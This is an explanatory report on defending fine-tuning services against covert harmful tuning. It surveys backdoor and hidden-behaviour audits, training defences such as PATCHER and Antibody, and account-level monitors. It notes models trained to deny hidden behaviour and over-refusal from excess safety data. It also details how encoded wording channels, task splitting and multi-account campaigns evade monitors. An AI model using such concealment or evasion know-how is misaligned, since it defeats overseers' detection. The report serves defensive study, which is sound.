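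The test used nine versions of Llama 3.3 70B that had been covertly tuned to answer encoded harmful requests. A second model condensed the tuned models' answers to the test into five guesses about the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 57.8% of trials, and the method identified the behaviour at least once in seven of the nine models. The tuned models' answers indicated that they would comply with harmful requests but never mentioned the encoding.

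The extra weights also helped an auditing agent on *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models, each trained to conceal one of 14 behaviours. The agent succeeded in 59% of cases with them, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. This result matters because a covert fine-tuner could also train a model to deny its hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* also cautions that some training methods make models unusually easy to audit, a concern Szablewski and colleagues share.

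Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their method has a high false positive rate. Models without a hidden behaviour tend to report one of the behaviours that the extra weights were trained to describe. Allowing five guesses per model makes this worse for a provider, because the experiment does not penalise four wrong guesses but a provider would have to check each one. The method still suits a fine-tuning service because most of the work is done once per base model and each later check takes little more.

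### Comparing the weights

The weights themselves also record what training changed. In *Watch the Weights* (2025), Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the base model's weights from the tuned model's,

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base,

and split the result into separate directions by singular value decomposition:

ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Each uᵢ is a direction in which the training changed the output of that part of the model, and σᵢ is the size of the change. The researchers keep the 20 largest directions from two matrices in each layer. As the model processes ordinary conversations, they measure how closely its activations line up with each direction and record the highest and lowest values so far. They flag any prompt or answer that produces a value outside this range.

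Among n comparable conversations, the latest has a 1/n chance of setting a new high in a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so after a million conversations the false positive rate is at most about 0.26%.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested their method on nine groups of models trained to comply with harmful requests that contained a secret trigger. In eight groups, it flagged at least 93% of the answers to triggered requests, with false positive rates below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger consisted of words also common in the ordinary conversations.

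These rates apply to individual exchanges with a model in use, not to the share of harmful jobs a provider would catch before release. To test a new model, the researchers suggest running many conversations through it and reading the ones at the extremes of each direction. This revealed habits in popular open models, such as Qwen's fondness for emoji. But the method can't reveal a trigger that none of the conversations contains. The researchers had public models in mind, whose training data are often unavailable. A fine-tuning provider could include the customer's training prompts among the conversations, so that any trigger would be there to find. This seems an obvious improvement, but it is untested.

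*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) tests models without conversations, by examining only the small add-on that many tuning jobs train in place of the full weights. The method perfectly separated add-ons with hidden triggers from harmless ones in test sets for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The perfect scores suggest that the two groups differed in some consistent way, which might not hold for a new kind of covert data. The paper leaves adversaries who adapt to the method for future work.

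A provider could also test the tuned model for hidden behaviours by retraining it briefly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a model with a hidden behaviour needs fewer training steps to show it openly than a model that never had it. In the experiments, training only 3–25% of each model's weights distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from the original Qwen3-14B. The auditor has to name the behaviour in advance, which is easier for a known danger such as help with weapons than for an unknown trait. If an honest customer's tuning weakened a model's refusals, that model might also learn such a behaviour faster than the base model, so this test too would need many harmless jobs for comparison.

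Egler and colleagues expect that access to activations and model comparisons would improve their auditor. They couldn't use either in their test because the 13 tuned models run on OpenAI's machines and customers see only the models' answers.

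## Making the model harder to misuse

The checks described so far all depend on recognising harmful text, a pattern in the file or bad behaviour in the tuned model. A provider can also change the training so that harmful data do less damage, even if nobody notices them. This is possible on a hosted service because the customer controls only the data, as *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) notes.

The provider can add safety samples to the fine-tuning data, limit how far fine-tuning changes the model, or train the base model in advance to resist harmful data. But these methods mostly protect refusals, which a covert fine-tuner can leave intact. Removing dangerous knowledge from the model addresses this case more directly.

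### Adding safety samples

A safety sample normally pairs a harmful request with a refusal. If such samples make up a share s of the combined file, training lowers

L_mix(θ) = (1 − s) · L_user(θ) + s · L_safe(θ),

where L_user is the loss on the customer's samples and L_safe the loss on the safety samples. The second term gives the model a reason to keep refusing, which the insurer's letters don't.

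In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) mixed between 100 and 2,000 safety samples into 20,000 everyday instructions. Adding a few hundred, about 3% of the training data, made Meta's early LLaMA models substantially safer without a significant loss on standard benchmarks. When they added too many, the models began to refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill weeds.

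Those models had no earlier safety training, so the experiment showed that a few samples can create refusals. Preserving refusals through a customer's fine-tuning job has proved less predictable. *DataRx* (2026) reports highly inconsistent results from mixing in randomly chosen safety samples. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that adding more samples doesn't always help, so it looks for the most effective ones instead. It also found that adding more can cause needless refusals, which would make the model of little use to the insurer, who needs it to discuss arson.

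A company that hosts another developer's model, as Amazon does, may not have the original safety data. *GR-SAP* (2026) proposes that the provider instead send prompts to the model before tuning, record its responses, and mix these pairs into the customer's file. This can only preserve what the model already does, including any bad answers it gave.

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes another method, BackdoorAlign, which puts a secret phrase into the safety samples. The provider later adds the same phrase to customers' prompts, which restores the model's refusals. This works only where the provider controls the prompts.

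### Limiting what the job can change

The provider can also penalise the training procedure for moving the weights too far. A method called Lisa alternates between the customer's samples and safety samples, and adds a penalty for distance from the previous weights:

L(θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ_prev‖².

A larger λ keeps the model closer to what it was before fine-tuning. Other methods mainly constrain the first few tokens of a response, because those tokens largely determine whether the model refuses.

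One fixed λ has to suit every customer. If it is too small, harmful samples get through, and if it is too large, the insurer pays for a model that has barely learned the company's style. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) therefore adapts the constraint during training. Its tests covered five models, each tuned on everyday instructions mixed with 1–9% harmful samples. Ordinary tuning led to many harmful answers even when only 1% of the samples were harmful. With the adaptive constraint, the models answered only 1–9% of harmful test requests and did as well on the ordinary task as the ordinarily tuned models.

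### PATCHER: rehearsing the attack

Preparing the base model takes place before any customer uploads data, so the provider pays for it once per model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which alternates between attacking the model and repairing it. In the attack stage, PATCHER trains a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps and records how the weights changed:

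δ = θ_attacked − θ.

In the defence stage, it trains the original model on safe answers for 1,000 steps, lowering

α · L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L_safe(θ).

With α set to 1/2, the model has to answer safely both with and without δ added to its weights. PATCHER then attacks the improved model and repeats the cycle, for a total of 15 cycles. An earlier method, TAR, computes a new attack for every defence step, so simulating long attacks takes too much compute. PATCHER instead uses the same δ for the whole defence stage.

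The researchers prepared Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, in five ways: with PATCHER, with plain safety training, and with three earlier defences called Vaccine, Booster and TAR. They then fine-tuned each version on 200 harmful samples mixed with 800 maths problems. On three sets of harmful requests, the PATCHER version gave harmful answers 18–27% of the time, compared with 39–59% for the version with plain safety training. The three earlier defences all did worse on average than plain safety training.

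The size of the improvement depends heavily on which model judges the answers. The table shows the average share of harmful answers across the three sets.

| Judge | Plain safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max (main results) | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 16.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4% | 15.7% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.5% | 10.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.5% | 11.5% |

PATCHER cut harmful answers by 59% according to the main judge, but only by 22–27% according to the other four. A student who labelled a sample of the answers agreed with about 78% of the main judge's flags. The published results of this check don't separate PATCHER from plain safety training, so they can't explain why the judges disagree much more about plain safety training than about PATCHER.

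PATCHER also suits open models better than it suits most fine-tuning APIs. The main tests retrained all the weights, whereas many services train only a small add-on. In four tests with add-ons, PATCHER's average rate of harmful answers ranged from 10.6 percentage points below that of plain safety training to 1.4 points above it. The defence was also weaker under some other training settings and objectives, though the provider of a hosted service can restrict those.

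PATCHER seems to do little harm to performance on the customer's task. After fine-tuning on two ordinary datasets, models prepared with PATCHER did at least as well on tests of general knowledge and instruction-following as models given plain safety training. With add-ons, the PATCHER models scored only 17–20% on maths problems, compared with 30% when fine-tuning retrained all the weights. But models given plain safety training scored only 16% with the same add-ons, so PATCHER is probably not the main cause of the low scores. Preparing the model took 2.25 hours instead of one, or 1.55 hours with more processors.

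### Antibody: protection before and during the job

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, combine a prepared base model with a change to the customer's job. Their preparation tries to leave harmful samples with little influence on the weights. Let L_harm be the loss on harmful answers, which falls as the model becomes more likely to give them. Antibody trains the model to refuse while also lowering

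L_sharp(θ) = L_harm(θ) − min L_harm(φ),

where the minimum runs over all weights φ within a small distance ρ of θ. If L_sharp is near zero, no small change to the weights makes harmful answers much more likely, so a harmful sample gives the training procedure little to follow. A further term trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful step.

Small effects can still add up over a long job, so the second stage gives each sample a weight. For a sample with prompt xᵢ and response yᵢ, Antibody compares the probability of the response with that of a generic refusal y_r:

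rᵢ = log [p(yᵢ | xᵢ) / p(y_r | xᵢ)].

It then divides the influence within each batch of B samples according to

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ / τ),

where the sum runs over the batch and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. At τ = 1, a sample whose score is 3 below another's gets about a twentieth of its weight. The model recalculates the scores throughout the job, so harmless samples tend to gain influence as it learns the task.

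The main test used Llama-2-7B and a training file in which a fifth of the samples were harmful. The table compares Antibody with ordinary safety training and tuning.

| Customer's task | Harmful answers, ordinary | Harmful answers, Antibody | Task score, ordinary | Task score, Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling sentiment | 36.3% | 1.5% | 92.7% | 93.6% |
| Sorting news articles | 34.6% | 1.2% | 85.4% | 87.3% |
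| Maths problems | 23.9% | 1.2% | 10.9% | 15.1% |
| General instructions | 39.5% | 24.2% | 61.4% | 58.1% |

Antibody's average rate of harmful answers was 7.0%, compared with 15.3% for Lisa and 19.0% for Booster. It did much worse on general instructions, the task most like an insurer's letters, where about one answer in four was still harmful and the task score fell. That result comes from a single run. Booster and Lisa combined came close to Antibody on the three narrower tasks and did better on Gemma-2-9B, with 2.7% harmful answers compared with Antibody's 4.7%.

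On the maths task, preparing the base model for low L_sharp cut harmful answers from 23.9% to 13.0%. Weighting the samples lowered the rate to 4.4%, and adding the refusal term lowered it further to 1.2%. Preparation took 5.8 hours instead of one. Each customer's job took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26, a 77% increase that the provider would have to bear or pass on. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that Antibody fails when training steps are very large.

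### Resistance under continued training

A defence that survives a short attack may still fail under a longer one. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six earlier defences to four open models and trained each defended model for three passes through 9,000 harmful samples. They did this at three training speeds, for 72 runs in total, and scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how useful they were.

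All 72 models ended more harmful than they started, by 0.37 points on average. At the highest speed, the six defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended version's 0.528. One defence, VAA, kept the score below 0.07 on the Zephyr model, but it had already cut Zephyr's score on general-ability tests from 0.66 to 0.43 before the attack. Some other attacks also damaged the model's abilities, which makes the resulting model less useful to an attacker.

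Zloczower and colleagues reviewed 15 defences and propose that the defences fail because each one assumes a limited attacker. Some protect the model against small changes to its weights, while others simulate a short attack. Several make harmful training damage the model's general abilities, but the link between the two also exists only in the weights and can weaken as they change.

Suppose a defence keeps the model safe within a distance of 1 from its starting weights, and each training step moves the weights by 0.01 in the same direction. After 100 steps, the model reaches the edge of this region, beyond which the defence doesn't guarantee safety. Enlarging the region only raises the number of steps needed to leave it. The experiments fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the researchers didn't measure when each model left its protected region.

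Neither PATCHER nor Antibody was among the six. PATCHER's own tests included attacks much longer than the 300 steps it simulates, and it continued to protect better than plain safety training as the attack went on. But its protection weakened when the attacker had more samples. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar weakness in Booster, whose method closely resembles Antibody's preparation stage. When a fifth of the samples were harmful, the rate of harmful answers with Booster rose from 1.6% for a file of 500 samples to 44.5% for a file of 2,500.

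The result applies most directly to open models, where the attacker decides how long to train and the developer can no longer intervene. A fine-tuning provider can cap the length of a job and enforce a constraint at every step, so methods applied during training have an advantage over only preparing the model beforehand. But customers can lengthen training by uploading larger files, and some services let them start a new job from a tuned model. If each job may move the weights a distance r from its own starting point, ten jobs in a row could move them up to 10r. The provider can prevent this by measuring the distance from the original base model in every job.

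### Covert data leave refusals alone

The tests of PATCHER and Antibody used openly harmful samples for fine-tuning and then counted harmful answers to plain requests. A covertly tuned model can refuse all of those requests and still give prohibited information in replies that the same judges would mark as harmless. A rate of 0% on such a test would therefore be very weak evidence that a defense prevents covert fine-tuning.

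Antibody also weights each training sample by a score computed from that sample alone. A covert sample pairs a permitted request with one of the base model's usual responses, so the response is far more likely than a refusal and the sample gets a high weight. Antibody could give the covert samples more weight than the insurer's, because the base model assigns a lower probability to the insurer's house style.

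Safety samples have a different problem. They don't conflict with the hidden rule, so the model can lower both terms of L_mix by refusing harmful requests and following the rule everywhere else. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) gives related evidence from samples that were all appropriate in their own setting. Training on research data made four models behave worse in a privacy-sensitive setting, and general safety data did not reliably fix this, even when there was four times as much of it as there was data in the training file. That study involved no hidden rule, but its safety samples failed in a similar way because they didn't address the behaviour that had changed.

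Limiting how much fine-tuning can change the model doesn't require knowing what the customer is teaching, so it could in principle obstruct a hidden rule. But it would probably obstruct honest customers first. If the base model uses a wording a quarter of the time and the tuned model always uses it, the relative entropy between their outputs is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Teaching the model to always use a company phrase that it would otherwise use once in 1,000 times takes about 10 bits. A limit strict enough to block the hidden rule would therefore leave the insurer with almost none of its own phrasing. This comparison is only a rough guide, because limits on the weights don't translate exactly into limits on the outputs.

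### Removing dangerous knowledge

A model can't reveal what it doesn't know. The developer can filter dangerous material out of the pre-training data, the general text from which the model first learns, or try to make a finished model forget it, which researchers call unlearning. A simple form of unlearning lowers

L_keep(θ) − β · L_forget(θ),

where L_keep is the loss on material the model should retain and L_forget the loss on the dangerous material. The minus sign makes the dangerous text less probable, and β sets how strongly.

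This would help against covert fine-tuning if, as Davies and colleagues suspect, tuning only redirects knowledge the model already has. Their choice of test questions is consistent with that, because existing models could already answer them. Let A be the correct answer to a prohibited question, G everything the tuned model has worked out about it, and W the wording of the reply. The wording can depend on the answer only through what the model has worked out, so

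I(A; W) ≤ I(A; G).

If the model contains no information about the subject, the right-hand side is zero. Even if the model followed the hidden rule perfectly, its replies would convey only guesses, which would be right about 25% of the time on questions with four options. The provider wouldn't have to find the covert samples or work out the rule.

Filtering has the more encouraging results so far. According to Nguyen and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that removing dangerous and dual-use knowledge from pre-training data can make a model far more resistant to later harmful fine-tuning. The model then has no hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to bring back.

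Unlearning starts from a model that has already learned the material, and later training may restore it. A 2025 method is meant to prevent this by training the model to keep forgetting even when its weights change slightly. Its developers used it to remove hazardous biological knowledge. Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to suppress harmful answers in general, and it was one of the six defences that eroded. Their result gives reason to doubt that unlearning lasts, but it doesn't show whether the original method would keep specialist biology out of a model. They also cite earlier research in which changes as minor as a different random seed overturned the original conclusions about RepNoise, a method meant to scramble a model's internal representation of harmful material.

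Removal also makes the model less useful to honest customers. The customer who tuned a model on protein sequences and diseases might need some of the same biology that a filter would remove. The approach is most practical for narrow subjects such as dangerous pathogens, and much less practical for fraud or malware, which draw on ordinary writing and programming skills. Filtering has to happen before pre-training, so a provider can't apply it to a model it already has. A provider could offer a filtered model for fine-tuning and keep the full one for customers who don't tune, but it would have to train and maintain both.

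A customer who has the missing dangerous knowledge can also supply it in the training file or a later prompt, and the model may then help to explain or apply it. A pointwise screen can catch technical instructions that are written openly, and a customer who already has them gains less from the model. But Kaunismaa and colleagues made open models more capable of harmful tasks by training them on harmless-looking answers, so some of the missing ability could return through samples that pass the screen.

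## Monitoring use and controlling access

Someone who covertly fine-tunes a model must still send it prompts to benefit from it, and on a hosted service every prompt and reply passes through the provider's machines. The provider can monitor these prompts and replies, and it can also decide beforehand who may fine-tune a model. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey of current practice, lists monitoring and access control as the two safeguards that developers apply at deployment.

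### One exchange or a whole history

A filter on prompts and answers computes f(x, y) for each exchange and then forgets it. It therefore shares the limit of a pointwise screen of the training data, and treats the three-thousandth harmless exchange exactly like the first. The two monitors that Davies and colleagues added to GPT-4o worked this way. An account-level monitor computes a function of all n exchanges so far,

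F((x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)),

so it can flag a customer even though no single exchange is objectionable.

The simplest signals in a user's history are volume and repetition. An insurer's traffic follows the working week, and its prompts vary from one policyholder to the next. Thousands of prompts that differ by only a few words and arrive at a steady rate through the night suggest that a program is collecting answers. The program may be legitimate, since a retailer sorting its catalogue would produce the same pattern. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests watching for near-copies of requests that the model has already refused, and for sudden changes in what a user seems to want. Near-copies of refused requests are a poor sign of covert fine-tuning, because a successfully tuned model answers the first time.

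A fine-tuning provider also has the training file and can compare it with later prompts. Similarity alone isn't suspicious, because honest customers train a model on the kind of prompt they plan to send. A stronger sign of misuse would be prompts that keep the layout of the training samples but change the subject, such as questions about toxins sent to a model tuned to label insurance letters. Davies and colleagues found that a hidden rule carried over to subjects outside the training file, so a covert fine-tuner has a reason to switch subjects. If the provider found an unexplained link between prompts and wording in the file, it could also check whether the link continues in later traffic. Nobody seems to have tested either comparison.

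Fine-tuning also makes monitoring easier because every prompt to a tuned model carries that model's identifier, so the provider can keep a history of each model's use. An ordinary user can spread requests over many accounts, but a covert fine-tuner who did so would normally have to tune a copy of the model in each one, and the provider could compare the training files.

### Tests of monitors with memory

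The shortest history that is useful to monitor is a single conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests monitors on conversations in which a user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests. The best designs reached an AUC of 0.95. AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

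A monitor can have a high AUC and still raise too many false alarms for a provider to act on its scores. Pramod and colleagues therefore also measured the detection rate with the false positive rate held below 10%, which is still a lenient limit. They also checked whether each monitor's first flag was timely, meaning that it came between the AI's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task, typically a stretch of ten messages. All the monitors did poorly on this measure when the user had split up the task. A late flag can justify closing an account, but by then the customer already has the answer.

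Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, extended the history to everything a user had asked. Their monitor scores each prompt and gives the 30 most suspicious ones to a language model judge, which decides whether the user is harmful. They simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 prompts. The table shows the AUC for two judges.

| Judge | Single prompts | User history |
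|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, retrained on similar attacks | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model gained more, probably because it reasoned better about several prompts together. Even at 0.86, the monitor would rank a harmless user as more suspicious than a harmful one in about one in seven pairs. Mixing harmful requests with many harmless ones also raised the false positive rate considerably.

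This monitor stores past prompts, but it chooses which to keep by scoring each one separately. If all of a customer's prompts look equally innocent, the 30 it keeps are close to a random selection. Isak and Dressman (*Magnet*, 2026) object more generally to any monitor that must decide early which parts of a history to keep, because a harmless-looking piece may become important only when a later session supplies the rest.

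Their alternative starts with a list of the components that various attacks require. A phishing kit, for example, needs a page that captures passwords and code that sends email. For each session s, the monitor records a row of zeros and ones, vₛ, showing which components the model produced. It combines the S sessions of one user with a logical OR,

I = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ v_S,

and flags the user when I contains a set fraction of the components of any attack. A component obtained in March still counts in June, and harmless sessions in between neither add to the inventory nor dilute it.

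The method depends on the model's output showing what the user obtained. If the model follows a hidden wording rule, its reply might be only a polite acknowledgement of a claim, and the inventory would stay empty. Magnet and the other two monitors are therefore better suited to catching a customer whose tuned model no longer refuses requests and helps in plain words. None of the three was tested on a model with a hidden wording rule.

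### How many exchanges a hidden answer takes

A hidden rule conveys information slowly, so using it takes many replies, which the provider can count. As a rough estimate, English text contains about one bit of information per letter, so a 1,000-word answer holds roughly 6,000 bits. If each reply is one of four equally likely wordings, it carries 2 bits, and conveying the whole answer would take about 3,000 replies.

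| What the customer wants to learn | Information | Exchanges at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four options is correct | 2 bits | 1 |
| Which of 1,000 options is correct | 10 bits | 5 |
| A 50-word instruction | 300 bits | 150 |
| A 1,000-word answer | 6,000 bits | 3,000 |

Mistakes would raise the number of exchanges needed. In Davies and colleagues' main experiment, the least accurate model chose the wrong option 18% of the time. If those mistakes were spread evenly across the other three options, each exchange would convey about 1 bit, and the long answer would take about 5,800 exchanges. Longer replies would reduce the number of exchanges because each reply can contain more than one choice of wording. At 20 bits per reply, 300 exchanges would be enough, so a provider that limits volume should count the length of replies as well as how many there are.

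A volume check therefore constrains long answers far more than short ones. It can't prevent a customer from learning which of four options is correct, but that customer has to know enough to write the options, as in Davies and colleagues' test. Someone who needs a method explained from the beginning needs a long answer, which the check constrains more.

Even 3,000 exchanges are not many for a business. An insurer that drafts 200 letters a day reaches that number in 15 working days, so an alarm at that level would go off for almost every successful customer. The provider would do better to count exchanges on a dangerous subject and compare the number with what is normal for that customer.

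Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, estimates how much such a comparison could reveal. The paper concerns customers who copy a model by collecting its answers, but the calculation also applies here. Suppose a share p of honest traffic already concerns the subject. Over n queries, an adversary can add only about

√(2p(1 − p) · n · ln(1/α))

more on that subject before the best possible test would be expected to notice, where α is the false positive rate. In Khilar's example, p is 1.48%, α is 1%, and the monitored accounts send 1,640 queries a week for 12 weeks. Honest traffic would include about 291 queries on the subject, and the adversary could add about 51. If all 342 were covert exchanges at 2 bits each, they would convey 684 bits, or a little over 110 words.

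That limit depends on the provider knowing what the customer's honest traffic looks like. The provider has no such baseline for a new account, and a content-moderation firm may send so many dangerous texts that a few hundred more would not stand out.

### Accounts that belong together

A customer can also divide the work among accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account.

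One of the prompts, as Anthropic paraphrases it, only asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and reason transparently. It contains nothing that a pointwise filter should flag. The pattern became clear when tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability, arrived from hundreds of accounts. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts. Anthropic used metadata from the requests to identify particular researchers at the company.

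These links are easier to interpret than the prompts, but they aren't always available. Khilar tested what a provider could learn from the queries alone. Some simulated campaigns drew their prompts from datasets used to train models and spread them over 50 accounts, each sending no more prompts than a typical user. A monitor that compared groups of accounts caught these campaigns in 86–100% of weeks of data not used to develop it, with false alarms in about 2%. On earlier data, monitors that analyzed each account separately caught almost none.

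The conditions favoured the monitor. The 50 accounts made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts it compared, and when the share was 2.5% or lower, Khilar found no detector that was both powerful and reliable. The final test covered only 17 weeks, which is too few to establish a false positive rate of 2%. Khilar calculates that even 24 weeks without a false alarm would be consistent with a true rate of about 12%.

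Honest customers also act in groups. Several accounts running the same standard maths test triggered one version of the monitor in about 80% of weeks, as often as the campaigns did. Khilar derives a limit from this that resembles the bound on pointwise checks. If an honest group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks, a test with false positive rate α has a detection rate of at most α/π for the campaign. For example, if such a group appears in one week out of ten and the false positive rate is 1%, the detection rate can't exceed 10%.

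The queries are more useful once the provider has found some of the accounts by other means. Khilar's method recovered 96–100% of a campaign's accounts when it started from 30% of them, although it was also given the campaign's size and a threshold based on the test data. A fine-tuning provider could start from accounts that share a payment card or uploaded similar training files.

### How providers review accounts

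Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* explains that authorised employees may examine content that classifiers have flagged or that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern of use, and then confirm or correct the classification. They work on secured machines and need a manager's approval for each request. For services hosted in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there. Microsoft may capture only a sample of the flagged prompts and answers, which makes the review less intrusive but also limits what reviewers can learn about a long history of use.

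A reviewer can use information that isn't in the traffic. If the customer with the protein data asked dangerous biological questions, a reviewer could look up the company, read its application and ask what the model is for. But a reviewer would not recognise a hidden wording rule by reading replies, and would need a statistic or an audit to reveal it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives examples of what account investigations find. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer that were running a partly automated romance scam, very likely from Cambodia. The scammers had used ChatGPT to translate messages between supervisors and staff and to write daily reports on how much money they expected from each victim. A few users gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. A covert fine-tuner has already tried to look ordinary and is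 unlikely to reveal their purpose so openly.

Banning accounts doesn't always stop the people behind them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian influence operation that returned after earlier action against it. Anthropic reports that the resellers behind some of the copying campaigns replaced each banned account with a new one, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

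These reports show that investigators can find real misuse by examining account histories and links between accounts. But the reports describe only the operations that investigators found, so we can't tell from them what share of misuse the companies detect. Anthropic gives no detection rate, and no provider appears to have published one for account-level monitoring of tuned models. The available measurements come from simulated users and campaigns.

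### Privacy, retention and shared accounts

An account-level monitor needs a record of the account, but providers promise to delete much of it. In *Azure OpenAI*, a reply on Microsoft's support forum, Purilla (February 2025) told a customer that the company keeps prompts and answers for 30 days for abuse monitoring. Extracting the 1,000-word answer would take 3,000 covert exchanges. A customer who sent 20 a day would need 150 days, and the provider would hold at most 600 of the exchanges at any time.

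The provider could keep a summary for longer than it keeps the text. Magnet's inventory takes only a few bits per user, and weekly counts by subject take little more. The summary contains only the features the provider chose in advance, so it wouldn't help the provider look for a pattern that somebody thinks of later. It is also a lasting profile of what a customer has asked about, which some customers will dislike as much as stored text.

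When Microsoft approves a customer for modified abuse monitoring, it does not store the customer's prompts and answers or have people review them. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to ask for this exemption, but for a tuned model it removes most of what an account-level monitor would use. The provider could require a thorough fine-tuning audit before granting the exemption, or refuse to combine it with fine-tuning on models that have dangerous abilities.

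The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that any monitoring governments require should focus on the most serious threats, to balance security with privacy. A fine-tuning provider could follow the same principle by keeping longer histories only for capable models and subjects such as pathogens. It could then delete the insurer's correspondence about burst pipes on schedule.

Misuse is harder to monitor and control when a customer has many users of its own. If the insurer puts its model on a website for 50,000 policyholders, the provider sees one account with an extremely varied history. One policyholder's attempts at misuse are hard to find in that history, and blocking the account would cut off everyone else. The provider could ask the insurer to label each prompt with a pseudonym for the policyholder who sent it, which would help if the insurer is honest. A dishonest customer could invent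 thousands of policyholders and divide the covert exchanges among them, so the provider should also keep a history for the whole model.

Brown et al. and Isak and Dressman avoid this problem by assuming that each user has one stable identifier. Isak and Dressman leave the case of activity spread over several accounts to future work.

Reviewers cost more than compute. Brown and colleagues' monitor stores a few prompts per user and needs one extra model call for each new request. Khilar's comparison of a week's accounts took about 0.2 seconds on one older graphics processor. Repeated testing, however, gives reviewers more to do. At a false positive rate of 1%, a harmless account that the provider tests every week would have a 41% chance of being flagged at least once within a year, if the tests were independent.

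Sequential tests can hold the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed level, however long the monitoring continues. The provider pays for this in time. According to Khilar, the best such test needs on average about

ln(1/α) / D

weeks, where D is the evidence that one week of traffic provides, in natural-log units. If α is 1% and D is 0.5, detection takes about nine weeks. A customer who needs only a short answer will have finished by then.

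### Who may tune which model

Access rules apply before there is any traffic to monitor. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, treats access control as a separate kind of safeguard that governs who can use a model. For fine-tuning, the provider has to find out who the customer is and what the model is for, and decide how much the customer may do at first and which base models to offer.

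Identity checks strengthen other safeguards by tying an account's history to a person or company, so a banned customer can't return just by using a new email address. They also help because most account-level monitors assume that each user has one identifier, and checks bring the service closer to that. Anthropic responded to the copying campaigns by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says were the routes people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. Providers would like to welcome all three groups, but a student or small start-up may find it harder to supply documents than a well-financed adversary with a front company.

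Identity checks mainly deter people who fear being traced, and give investigators a starting point. They don't reveal intent. An employee of a real company can misuse its account, and someone with no criminal record may want to build a weapon.

A provider that approves customers for specific uses can compare their behaviour with what it approved. If a retailer has declared that its model will only sort furniture into stockroom codes, the provider can restrict both the outputs in the training file and the model's replies to those codes, and question any prompt that isn't about furniture. Such a narrow approval constrains a customer with a hidden purpose more than a better classifier would. Approval is much less useful for a general writing assistant, because almost any prompt fits the stated purpose.

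A provider that approves a customer's purpose should apply that approval at every stage. Otherwise, honest customers with difficult data will pass one check and fail the next, as Ayala's organisation did.

Gradual access limits what a new customer can extract before the provider knows much about them. At 2 bits per exchange, a limit of 500 exchanges in the first month allows about 1,000 bits, or 170 words. The provider could also restrict new customers to small training files and a few base models, then relax the limits as they build up a normal history. The insurer could test its letter-writer with 500 exchanges a month but would need more to run its business, so the provider would need a quick way to raise the limit after a review. An adversary can still wait for the limits to relax, or buy an account that already has a good record.

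The simplest rule is to withhold fine-tuning from the most capable models. If Davies and colleagues are right that covert fine-tuning adds no knowledge, the choice of base model limits the harm even when every later check fails. Many honest customers would lose little, since they tune small models because these are cheaper and faster. Those with difficult technical tasks would lose more. A provider could offer them the stronger model after an identity check and an audit, or offer most customers a version without dangerous biological knowledge and reserve the full version for verified laboratories. OpenAI's withdrawal from self-serve fine-tuning will have a more drastic effect, though the company hasn't presented it as a safety measure.

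### The open-weight alternative

A determined person can avoid all of these rules by downloading an open-weight model and tuning it on private or rented hardware. That person doesn't need a hidden rule and can train the model to answer dangerous questions in plain words. On this view, restrictions on fine-tuning APIs burden insurers and retailers while the people they are meant to stop go elsewhere.

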